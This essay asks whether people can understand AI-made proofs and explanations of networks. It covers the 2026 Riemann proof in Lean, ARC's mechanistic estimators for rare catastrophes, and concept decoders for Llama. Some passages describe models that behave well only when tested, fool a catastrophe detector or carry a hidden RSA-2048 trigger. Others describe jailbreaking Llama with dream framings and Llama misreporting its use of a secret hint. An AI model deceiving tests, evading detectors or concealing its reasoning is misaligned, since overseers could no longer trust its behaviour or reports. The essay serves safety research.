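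Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* put the proof of the classification of finite simple groups at 15,000 pages in 1985. Fukui (2026) discusses the proof in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians have come to accept proofs. Fukui counts hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors and notes that no referee ever read the whole proof. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one case stayed open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it with more than 1,200 pages. Remmert and Waldecker study the roles of trust and consensus in the project in *Big mathematics*.

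Specialists nevertheless understood how the proof worked. Walter Feit and John Thompson had shown that every finite simple group, apart from those with a prime number of elements, contains a symmetry that undoes itself when repeated, like a half-turn. The elements that give the same result when combined with this symmetry in either order form a smaller group. For each possible smaller group, mathematicians worked out which simple groups it could come from. Different people could work on different parts of this plan, and a specialist in one part could see what it contributed to the rest.

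Rachel Thomas reported in *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (2015) that mathematicians were partway through rewriting the proof. They still have not finished. But the experts had understood the plan of the original proof even while part of it was missing.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers occur. A standard formula predicts 78,627 primes below a million, and there are actually 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error for primes below a million is at most about 550, and that this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted.

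On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17.4 million lines for the proof checker Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge's accompanying four-page note did not contain the argument. According to Fukui, he said he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics and did not want to post an enormous, unreadable document. A version in ordinary language would have been about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof within a day.

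Five days after the release, a rewrite by Sernau proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 150 times fewer than the original. Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide that reduces the central inequality to 13 statements that the guide leaves unproved. Within about two weeks of the release, *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) set out a version of about 700 pages that follows Sernau's arrangement but relies only on the mathematical literature, not the Lean files. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one essential bound unproved.

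The strategy fits on a page. Let R measure how far a certain weighted sum over primes, taken up to a number x, exceeds its expected value. The proof constructs a large family of functions and estimates, in two ways, a kind of volume that they span. One estimate is an upper limit, which falls as R rises, and the other is a lower limit. If we ignore a tiny difference between two dimensions in Liu's outline, the two limits together give

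$$A - 3L \;\le\; A - mR + L + 2I,$$

where A is a large quantity that appears in both estimates, L and I are error terms, and m is the number of steps in a chain of transformations called theta lifts. A cancels, which leaves

$$R \;\le\; \frac{4L + 2I}{m}.$$

The chain has about √x steps, so the limit on R is tight enough to give the square-root precision the hypothesis requires. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that length.

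Anyone who remembers school algebra can follow the cancellation. Establishing the two limits takes almost all of the 700 pages and draws on several specialised fields. Someone who has read only the outline knows what the long chain is for, but has to take both limits on trust.

Probably no one yet understands the whole argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying, a few days after the release, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The 700-page version shows that a proof of that length can be written, but it is weaker evidence that a person has understood one, because AI systems helped Liu with drafting, reasoning and checking.

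It would be better evidence if people could use the method on something new, and this may already be happening. On 29 November, Liu and the company Axiom Math separately released proofs of a related hypothesis for a wider class of functions. Both proofs used the same strategy but completed it in different ways. Here too, it is hard to tell how much of the understanding was human. Fukui calls the gap between certifying a theorem and understanding it an "understanding debt", and thinks the gap will close only when people can use the ideas.

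In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from, and that the AI proofs have not met this standard. Their definition would change what we call the Lean files, but people would still have good reason to believe the theorem and have to work to understand it.

### Other AI proofs of 2026

On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them. All three relied heavily on AI. The first, about an idealised fluid without viscosity, came with a proof written for people to read. The second, about fluids with viscosity, came with a rougher paper, but its strategy was still broadly clear. It used a computer to find an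 approximate solution, then proved that an exact one lies close by. The Riemann proof ranked last because it existed only in Lean. Since all three results were new, the ranking mainly reflected how much work had gone into explaining them.

Readers have learned a surprising amount from a proof about multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method for two n-by-n tables takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method repeatedly lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.81. Later work lowered it to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI released a method, found by one of its internal models, that lowers it to 9/4. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Rafael Pass then published an independent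 proof. In November OpenAI added a 111-page paper proving that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) notes that Lean had checked part of the argument.

Two outside mathematicians who read that paper found a second major result in it. Along the way, the model had proved that, to check whether all the items in a list are different, a certain kind of circuit needs more components per item as the list gets longer. Researchers had looked for such a result since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed this one, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026). To recognise its importance, the two mathematicians must have followed at least that part of the proof and known what other researchers had been trying to show.

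In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The proof constructs spaces that can be matched continuously, but not smoothly, with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. The main paper is 177 pages long (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture*).

Kim Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, recognised the approach at once. One of the two proofs uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had helped to invent for studying four-dimensional spaces. Lean has checked only the other proof. Within a day or so, Morrison had published a plan for formalising the lasagna proof and invited others to improve the plan. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers also make claims that Lean has not checked. People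 who want to rely on those claims therefore have a practical reason to read the papers.

### Ideas and enumeration

Some long proofs are long mainly because nobody has tidied them up. The Riemann proof lost more than 99% of its lines in five days, and Alpöge had guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Long lists of cases are much harder to remove than unnecessary steps. Twenty years of work on the four-colour theorem shortened its list of configurations by only a little more than half.

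A smaller file is not always easier to understand. The certificate for the Pythagorean triples is about 3,000 times smaller than the full record only because it omits parts that a computer has to reconstruct. The shorter versions of the Riemann proof removed steps that the argument didn't need, so they take less work to read as well as less storage.

People seem to absorb a machine's proof most easily when it contains ideas they can use again, especially if those ideas build on ones they already have. Morrison knew what lasagna modules were for, and the readers of the matrix paper knew which results about circuits were missing. In the proof about Pythagorean triples, each case ends in its own contradiction, and working through a thousand of them hardly prepares a person for the next. The classification contains both ideas and long lists of cases, and people managed it because they could use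 the ideas to divide up the cases.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Claude may have found the proof this way, but a long search can end in a clearly structured argument. Similarly, an AI system might need an enormous search to find a network's mechanisms, and then be able to describe some of them briefly.

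It's also too early to conclude that people can't understand the Riemann proof. By early December, nobody had studied it for more than about two weeks. Other mathematicians needed years to write full accounts of Grigori Perelman's proof of the original Poincaré conjecture, which he posted in 2002 and 2003.

### Where proofs and networks differ

The mathematicians who shortened the Riemann proof could discard any part of it, as long as they still proved the same theorem. Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, hopes that each result will eventually get "its right proof rather than its first proof". People who explain a network don't have this freedom, because a faithful account has to describe the method the network uses, even if that method is roundabout. For example, ARC's hand-built network for finding the second-largest number used a different method from the trained one, so it couldn't serve as an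 explanation of it.

A theorem also has a short, exact statement, so people can judge whether a simpler proof is good enough. Writing that statement correctly takes care. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's library depended on an arbitrary value that Lean assigns to a function at a point where it is undefined. If that value had been zero, the formal version would have been false for that reason alone. The value is about −0.98, as Fukui reports, and the current version excludes the point. This was settled before anyone had a proof, so when Alpöge's arrived, people could agree on exactly what it had to establish. There is no such statement of how a model works, so a checker can't confirm that a readable summary has kept everything important about the model.

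Mathematicians can also choose what to read. OpenAI released hundreds of AI solutions in October 2026, and specialists naturally start with the ones that look interesting. They can leave a proof that only enumerates cases to the checker, since all they lose by not reading it is insight. A model contains whatever mixture of general methods and memorised exceptions training has produced, and people who want to know whether it is safe can't skip the dull parts, because those may not be harmless. The machine proofs that people have learned from are therefore a favourable sample.

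A formal proof also differs from an account of a network in its vocabulary. Formal proofs use definitions that people wrote, and Zador notes that the Riemann proof required no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell. A specialist who starts reading it in the middle will recognize at least some of the objects. Training does not require a network to compute with human concepts, so an AI system that wrote an account of a network might first have to teach its readers some new concepts. Mathematicians do learn new concepts, including strange ones, but usually because they expect to use them for years.

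In some ways a model is easier to study than a proof. An account that covers most of a model's mechanism can still be useful, while a proof with one missing step may establish nothing. Readers can also test their understanding by predicting what the model will do and then running it.

But they would have much less time. Mathematicians could spend decades on the classification because the list of simple groups will never change. Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then K3.1 Pro while people were still using K2, and each new model would need its own account because its weights are different. If models shared many mechanisms, people could learn those once and then read only about the differences. Otherwise they would have to understand each model before its successor replaced it, and two weeks of intense work by mathematicians and AI systems only shortened the Riemann proof to 700 pages.

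## How would an algorithm use an explanation that no person can read?

If people can't keep up with the account of each new model, they could leave it to an algorithm. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants an algorithm to use the explanation of a network to calculate how likely the network is to do something terrible. People would see only the resulting probability. ARC expects that the explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

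### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

ARC starts from a simple way of making a model safer. Developers build a catastrophe detector, a program that examines a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector might consist of several AI systems that investigate the output together. One algorithm then looks for kinds of input that lead to catastrophes more often, while another adjusts the model so that they happen less often. Both algorithms need to know

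$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))\,],$$

which is the average result of the detector C on the outputs of the model M, for inputs x drawn from some distribution D. Since the detector returns only 0 or 1, this average is the probability of a catastrophe.

Developers could use sampling to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, but that doesn't work for rare events. If the chance is one in a billion, a million runs will almost certainly turn up nothing, just as they would if the chance were zero. Developers also can't produce some inputs. ARC gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that developers may have no way to factor it. Developers would still want to train this behaviour out of the model, in case somebody else finds the factors.

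Knowing the structure of the model and the detector can make the calculation far easier. Suppose the explanation shows that the detector returns 1 only when an output meets three conditions, that each has a chance of one in a million, and that they are independent of one another. The probability of a catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Estimating the three conditions takes about 3 million samples, whereas someone who waited for the catastrophe itself would need about 10¹⁸. (A million samples would show each condition only about once, so the estimate would be very rough. With 100 million samples for each condition, it would typically be off by about 17%.)

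The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If every output that met one condition also met the other two, the real probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Measuring how often each condition holds separately would not reveal the mistake.

A person could easily follow this explanation. ARC believes that the structure of real networks is generally far too complicated for people to follow, so it wants an algorithm to use explanations of them instead.

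### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls such an algorithm an estimator. It takes the network's weights θ, an explanation π and an error tolerance ε, and returns an estimate of the network's average output. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, one would treat the model and the detector as a single network.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that estimators can do at least as well as sampling. In its first version, every network architecture has an estimator that can stay within the following limits for any weights, as long as it receives the right explanation:

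| | Limit |
|---|---|
| Size of the explanation | A fixed multiple of the size of the weights |
| Running time | A fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times |
| Squared error | ε² times the variance of the network's output |
| Method | Mechanistic, meaning deduced from the network's structure |

The limits on time and error match what sampling achieves. With a tolerance of 0.01, for example, sampling takes 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, so the permitted squared error is 0.000025, which corresponds to an error of half a percentage point.

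ARC thinks an explanation about as large as the model's weights is always enough, because it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to contain much more structure than its size allows. For Kimi K2, such an explanation would be about two terabytes.

The first version is flawed because the explanation could contain only the right answer. The estimator would copy that answer and meet the limits on size, time and error without using any of the network's structure.

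To prevent this, ARC splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. Whoever writes the explanation doesn't know which context will come up, and the estimator has to work out the average output for a context chosen at random. The limit on its error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big],$$

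where G is the estimator. If the context is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, each perhaps with its own answer. No explanation has room for a list of them, so it has to describe something that many contexts have in common.

This limit applies to the average over all contexts. ARC can't require accuracy in every context, because a context might encode an arbitrary program that nobody could have anticipated when writing the explanation. So an estimator could satisfy the principle and still be badly wrong in a few contexts.

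Merely matching sampling would also help little with rare catastrophes. An event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ has a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. With a tolerance of 0.01, the permitted squared error is 10⁻²², so the estimate can be off by 10⁻¹¹, which is ten million times the probability. An estimator that always returned zero would be well within the limit. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. This is a further conjecture, and the principle could be true even if the conjecture is false.

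### Deducing instead of sampling

Ordinary sampling already meets the limits on time and error without an explanation of the network, so the principle is interesting only because the estimator has to be mechanistic. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour, whether in the whole network or in its parts.

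To see how strict this is, imagine a network that takes 20 bits as input, so that there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. A rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the 100 outputs it knows and leaves the rest at 0, which gives

$$\frac{100}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.0001.$$

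If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is badly wrong until an explanation shows why the output is always 1.

The rule makes more sense for a network that might be trying to pass its tests, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* points out that a highly intelligent system may not fall for situations designed to tempt it. Its good behaviour in a thousand tests would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when it isn't being tested.

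An explanation can help an algorithm without accounting for every detail. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 true-or-false inputs. A rough analysis predicts that it outputs TRUE half the time, but the real figure is 49%, a difference that sampling could detect with about 10,000 runs. One possible reason for the difference is that only ten of the inputs affect the output. An estimator given this fact can try all 1,024 combinations of those ten inputs and count how many give TRUE. The explanation doesn't need to list which ones do, since that is a matter of chance. If there is only time to try 512, the estimator can assume that half of the rest give TRUE, which is still slightly better than sampling.

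The explanation therefore supplies the structure, and the estimator handles the incidental detail. The concept of sophistication rests on a similar distinction. ARC suspects that explanations will turn out to be a form of compression.

### Following statistics through a network

ARC's most developed estimator, cumulant propagation, starts with statistics about the inputs, such as their averages, and calculates the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn. It doesn't need to run the network on any actual input.

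Averages alone are not enough, as a small circuit shows:

$$(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2)\ \text{AND}\ (x_2 \text{ AND } x_3)$$

If each input is true half the time, each bracket is true a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of one in 16 for the whole circuit. But x₂ appears in both brackets, so the circuit is true whenever all three inputs are true, which happens one time in eight. To avoid this error, an estimator has to keep track of how quantities vary together.

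Cumulants are statistics that do this. They include the mean, the variance, the covariance of two quantities, and higher-order versions that describe how three or more quantities are related. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other and turns negative results into zero, so its output is always 0. An estimator that used only how each neuron varied separately, and treated them as independent, would predict a positive average (about 0.3, if each neuron's input follows a standard bell curve). An estimator that also used their covariance would calculate that the difference never varies and correctly predict 0.

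Higher orders are more accurate but take more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 ordered pairs and almost 17 million ordered triples. ARC uses the highest order that takes no more computation than sampling.

The method works well on wide networks with random weights and few layers. ARC tested it on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and its best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Their advantage was even greater for rare outputs, because N samples are almost useless for estimating probabilities far below one in N, while an estimate based on cumulants doesn't depend on seeing the output occur.

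In 2024, ARC researchers Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in small language models. One method searched for inputs that led to the output, then corrected the estimate for the bias introduced by searching. The other fitted a distribution to the model's internal scores and extended it to values that the samples had not reached. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search method did best. But that method has to find an input that leads to the output, so it would not help if the trigger were as hard to find as the factors of RSA-2048.

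The results for random networks don't involve explanations, which are a central part of ARC's plan. Random weights contain no learned structure for an explanation to describe, and the estimator works without one. ARC plans to solve this case first, then work out how to update the estimate after each training step.

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network was on one with a random first layer and a trained second layer. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work on this network, because it leaves out the high-order cumulants, which training can make larger than the low-order ones. ARC instead starts from a polynomial, a sum of powers and products of the inputs, that closely approximates the network's output. The explanation consists of tables of the polynomial's coefficients, which the estimator combines to find the average output. In late 2025, ARC knew how to supply the tables when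 the hidden layer was wide enough, but had only partly worked out how to combine them efficiently.

These tables give some idea of what an explanation meant for an algorithm might look like. It would contain no named features or circuit diagrams. A person who read the coefficients one by one would learn very little, but the estimator could use them directly.

### A contest to beat sampling

In 2026 ARC and the company AIcrowd held a public contest to improve on these methods. Entrants wrote a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron in its last layer. Any method was allowed, including sampling. As AIcrowd explains, a count of arithmetic operations set the budget, so that faster computers gave no advantage. In the main rounds the score was

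$$\text{squared error} \times \max\!\left(0.1,\ \frac{\text{operations used}}{\text{budget}}\right),$$

and lower scores were better.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* acknowledges that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, although ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid it. The Phase 1 networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. Cumulant propagation breaks down as networks get deeper, because the statistics it passes on are approximate and each layer's errors affect the next.

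One entry, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, found that plain sampling with 5,000 inputs did 4.4 times better than a method that calculated the averages from the weights. Another, *Phase I Submission*, combined the two approaches. It used statistics to sort neurons into those that are almost always off, almost always on, or could be either, and then used the sorting to make sampling more precise. *Phase I Submission* warns that the method doesn't transfer easily to other kinds of network.

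For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to give cumulant methods a better chance. This had a dramatic effect. A one-person team, 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, published the details of an estimator that ranked about tenth in September:

| Version | Squared error | Share of budget used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's example, using means and covariances | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% (counted as 10%) | 3.93 × 10⁻⁷ |
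| With third-order cumulants | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% | 2.22 × 10⁻⁸ |
| With approximate fourth-order cumulants | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% | 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ |
| After further changes, mostly to save computation | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% | 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

Plain sampling would have scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 200 times worse than the final version. The top entries on the leaderboard used less compute and were at least as accurate, but 504aldo didn't know how they worked. The September rankings were provisional because AIcrowd awards prizes based on how each team's final entry performs on networks that nobody has seen.

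The better approach evidently depended on the network's shape. That is mildly encouraging for ARC, because large language models are very wide as well as deep. GPT-3, for instance, has 96 layers but passes vectors of 12,288 numbers between them, so its proportions are closer to those of Phase 2. But it also has attention heads and trained weights, which the contest did not involve.

An estimator can improve without anyone understanding why, as happened with the step to fourth-order cumulants. Calculating them in full would have used almost the entire budget. 504aldo found by measurement that, in each layer, the part that took the most computation was close to a fixed multiple of the covariances, and determined the multiples from eight public networks. This shortcut halved the error, but 504aldo says it is an open question why it works. Claude wrote all the code, while 504aldo chose the directions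 and ran the experiments.

The shortcut also fits poorly with ARC's rule, because it assumes that new networks will resemble the eight that 504aldo measured. This assumption is harmless for random networks, which all come from the same distribution, but it would be much riskier for a trained model that might behave unlike any other.

### Could anyone find the explanations?

The matching sampling principle guarantees only that a good explanation exists, so ARC also has a version that requires an algorithm to find it. The algorithm runs alongside training and records structure as it forms in the weights, using about as much computation as training itself. Each model would cost developers roughly twice as much, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

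In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes the programme as two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Suppose someone simulates billiard balls and finds, to their surprise, that the balls tend to gather on one side of the table. Christiano says that in essentially every case like this, people have eventually explained the result. Language models are an exception so far. Anyone can give GPT-5.6 a set of random maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict the number by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks models are just more complicated than other computations, and that this bet is very likely to succeed.

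The other bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. Training now finds much more complex behaviour automatically, so a similar search might find the explanations too. Christiano puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50", and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real data, and to answer questions that sampling can't.

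The history of mathematics is weaker evidence for the second bet than for the first. Mathematicians often explained a phenomenon long after noticing it, and a method that has to keep pace with training can't wait decades. ARC's own attempts are not encouraging either, since it has not fully explained AlgZoo's 432-parameter network. But in those attempts people mainly studied the finished weights, whereas the bet is about an automatic search during training, and nobody yet knows how to set up such a search. Christiano expects that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

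ARC believes that any method a model can't defeat has to monitor the training process. Its reason comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from the code beyond the program's output for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless, but someone who had watched the structure form could still describe it.

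This would limit who could use the method. People who download Kimi K2 don't receive a step-by-step record of how training changed the weights. If ARC is right, they might be unable to produce a reliable explanation themselves, and would depend on the developer having made one.

People might also be unable to check the explanation. Suppose that a training algorithm tries a huge number of random networks and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from what one would predict from its structure. An algorithm with access to the training process could record that the network's average output is unusual for its structure, but it could not give a short proof. The estimator would have to take that statement as true. ARC accepts this because a solution to the version with training would guarantee that the estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training. Requiring checkable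 explanations would mean allowing the estimator more time, by a factor equal to the number of parameters, which is a trillion for Kimi K2.

People would therefore need to trust the algorithm that produced the explanation, and to be sure that nobody had tampered with its output. A proof checker doesn't require such trust, because it rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it.

### Inputs that no formula describes

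In ARC's experiments the inputs follow a bell curve, so the estimator can start from an exact formula for their distribution. Nobody has such a formula for what people type into a chatbot, and no analysis of the weights could determine how often they ask for homework help or relationship advice.

ARC would learn such facts about the world from samples, even though it refuses to learn about the model that way. Its reason is that training has optimised the model's parameters to make its behaviour look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world to do either.

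In the simplest case, each input is a single number from a bell curve whose width is known but whose centre isn't. The estimator uses the samples only to estimate the centre, then calculates the network's average output over the whole curve. For the same number of samples, this is more accurate than running the network on each one and averaging the results. Language is far more complicated than a bell curve, and ARC has spent very little time on the general problem. The justification is also weaker for prompts written to trick the model, because the people writing them do choose their inputs to cause trouble.

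### The search for a formal test

Nobody can prove or disprove the matching sampling principle without a definition of "mechanistic." ARC's researchers have firm enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their own work, but AI systems are much better at problems with a purely formal goal. ARC therefore looked for a formal property to use in place of the term.

Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, describe what happened. With n samples, the expected squared error of sampling is V/n, where V is the variance. Adding this up for every number of samples gives

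$$V\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots\right),$$

which grows without limit. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always improves on sampling by enough to make the total finite. The improvement could be very slight. If the conjecture were true, an AI system might find mechanistic estimators just by looking for ones with a finite total.

They found several estimators with this property, including one for the fraction of solutions to a random logic puzzle. After about six months, as they were about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which makes the conjecture very likely false. They checked the counterexample in Lean and studied it enough to be confident that it is a fundamental obstacle, not a loophole in the wording. They did not think a proper explanation was worth the time to write, so they published a short summary by another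 AI model.

The test would have been imperfect in any case, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their samples evenly instead of choosing them at random, often have a finite total too, and they aren't mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues regard the counterexample as only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, which makes a weaker claim. They now think it was a mistake to devote about a person-year to a formal problem that AI systems could probably solve soon, and have moved more effort to conceptual work.

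### What people would still have to understand

Even if an algorithm read the explanation, people would have to understand the question it was answering. A probability of catastrophe applies to one input from a particular distribution. If a model answered ten billion prompts a day, a chance of one in a billion per prompt would mean ten catastrophes a day, while a chance of 10⁻¹⁸ would mean one in about 270,000 years. Both figures assume that people send prompts like those the estimate covered. If users start giving the model new kinds of work, an estimate that was correct for the old prompts may not hold for the new ones.

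They would also have to know what the detector counts as a catastrophe. A model more capable than the detector might produce a disastrous plan that looks harmless. The detector would return 0, so an estimator that accurately predicts the detector's output would put the probability of catastrophe near zero.

ARC's proposed solution, mechanistic anomaly detection, is to explain why the detector normally returns 0 and flag any input for which it returns 0 for a different reason. For example, a guard who sees a diamond on a security camera normally sees it because the diamond is there. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the guard sees the same picture for a different reason. Developers would then train the model to avoid both catastrophes and anomalies. So far this is mostly a hope. ARC's 2026 overview says that its author cannot explain how the method would work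 and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

Preventing catastrophes is also only part of what people want from a model. To train it towards good behaviour, ARC would need a mathematically defined function that scores how good its outputs are, even if the function were too slow to use in practice. One difficulty is rewarding the model for improving the world in the user's eventual judgement, rather than for persuading the user that the world has improved. The overview calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. An algorithm can't settle it by reading the explanation, because the explanation describes what the model does and contains nothing about what people should want.

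Finally, somebody would have to understand the estimator. People can evidently use one without understanding it, since another entrant in the White-Box Estimation Challenge counted 13 exact copies of 504aldo's program under other names. Understanding one takes more work, even for specialists studying random networks with 17 million parameters. One team tested the shortcut for fourth-order cumulants in its own estimator and found that it held almost perfectly in the first layer but hardly at all in the last. After the two sides exchanged detailed posts, 504aldo concluded that they had measured different quantities, and corrected a mistake in the original description.

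People could check an estimator on common behaviour by comparing its results with those of sampling. They couldn't do this for an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so their confidence in the estimate would have to come from knowing why the estimator works.

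## Can AI interpreters teach people what they find?

Understanding an estimator takes specialist knowledge, and it gives people only a number. AI interpreters answer questions in ordinary language, so almost anyone can use one, but people can get a true answer without understanding why it is true. If an interpreter correctly reports that a model is hiding the word "moon", the user learns a fact about the model. To understand that fact, they would also need to know what makes the model hide the word, well enough to say when it would stop.

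In December 2025 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research lab Transluce, proposed training AI assistants to understand a model better than any person could. Developers would give an assistant a task that it can do well only by learning about the model's internals, such as predicting what happens when someone alters them. Steinhardt expects that, with enough data and computing power, the assistant would approach a complete understanding of the model. But it would hold that understanding in its own weights, which are no easier to read than the model's, so Steinhardt wants developers to force the assistant to express what it learns in a form people can read, or to reward it for helping people.

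### A list of sixteen concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, describe a first version of this idea, which they built to explain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. One part, the encoder, reads Llama's activations about halfway through the network, where each token has a vector a of 4,096 numbers. It compares the vector with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 that match best:

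$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{Top}_{16}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b\big)$$

W_enc and b score the concepts, Top₁₆ sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and W_emb turns the result back into a vector, a′. The decoder is a copy of Llama with some extra trainable weights. It receives a′ and a question, but not the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it selects have to be useful for many different questions.

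The first stage of training uses ordinary web pages and needs no labels. Llama reads 32 tokens, the encoder compresses its activations for the last 16, and the decoder learns to predict the next 16 tokens. After 72 million tokens, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its users, such as their jobs. They left gender and age out of this second stage, and on those attributes the decoder did about as well as LatentQA, a similar decoder that receives the full activations.

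A separate program describes each concept in words, based on the texts that activate it most. These descriptions sometimes need interpretation. For example, in one conversation where Llama's user was male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

Huang and colleagues then tested the decoder on behaviour that Llama doesn't report accurately. They tricked Llama into giving instructions for up to 50 harmful acts, and asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about. When they disguised the request as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful act 50% of the time. LatentQA did so less than 30% of the time, as did Llama when the researchers asked it directly. In another test, they gave Llama the answer to a question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked afterwards whether Llama had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever method, while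 the decoder often mentioned the secret hint.

However, the decoder was best at revealing the hint when the researchers removed the limit of 16 concepts and gave it the full activations. For one way of disguising harmful requests, this more than tripled its score. But without the limit, people have no list of concepts to check the decoder's answer against.

That list is useful when the decoder's answer is surprising. Llama's stated reason for refusing harmful requests is usually to protect the user, but the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts. That description also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the match is weak evidence about Llama's reasons.

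A second example is more convincing. When Llama claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, the decoder sometimes mentions dates, and concepts for dates are active over 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons for dates corrects the mistake. These findings help a person understand why Llama gets the comparison wrong, but most of that understanding comes from the experiment on the neurons.

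### Models trained to explain themselves

An interpreter might do better if it resembles the model it explains. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what activates a feature, to predict how replacing an activation would change an output, and to predict whether removing a hint from the prompt would change an answer. They compared a copy of the model being explained with a different model, after giving both the same training. The table gives some of their results. The first row measures how well a description predicts where a feature is strongly active (100 would be perfect), and the other rows give the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

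| Task | Model explained | Copy of that model | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing whole activations | Llama | 49.7 | 21.1 (Qwen) |
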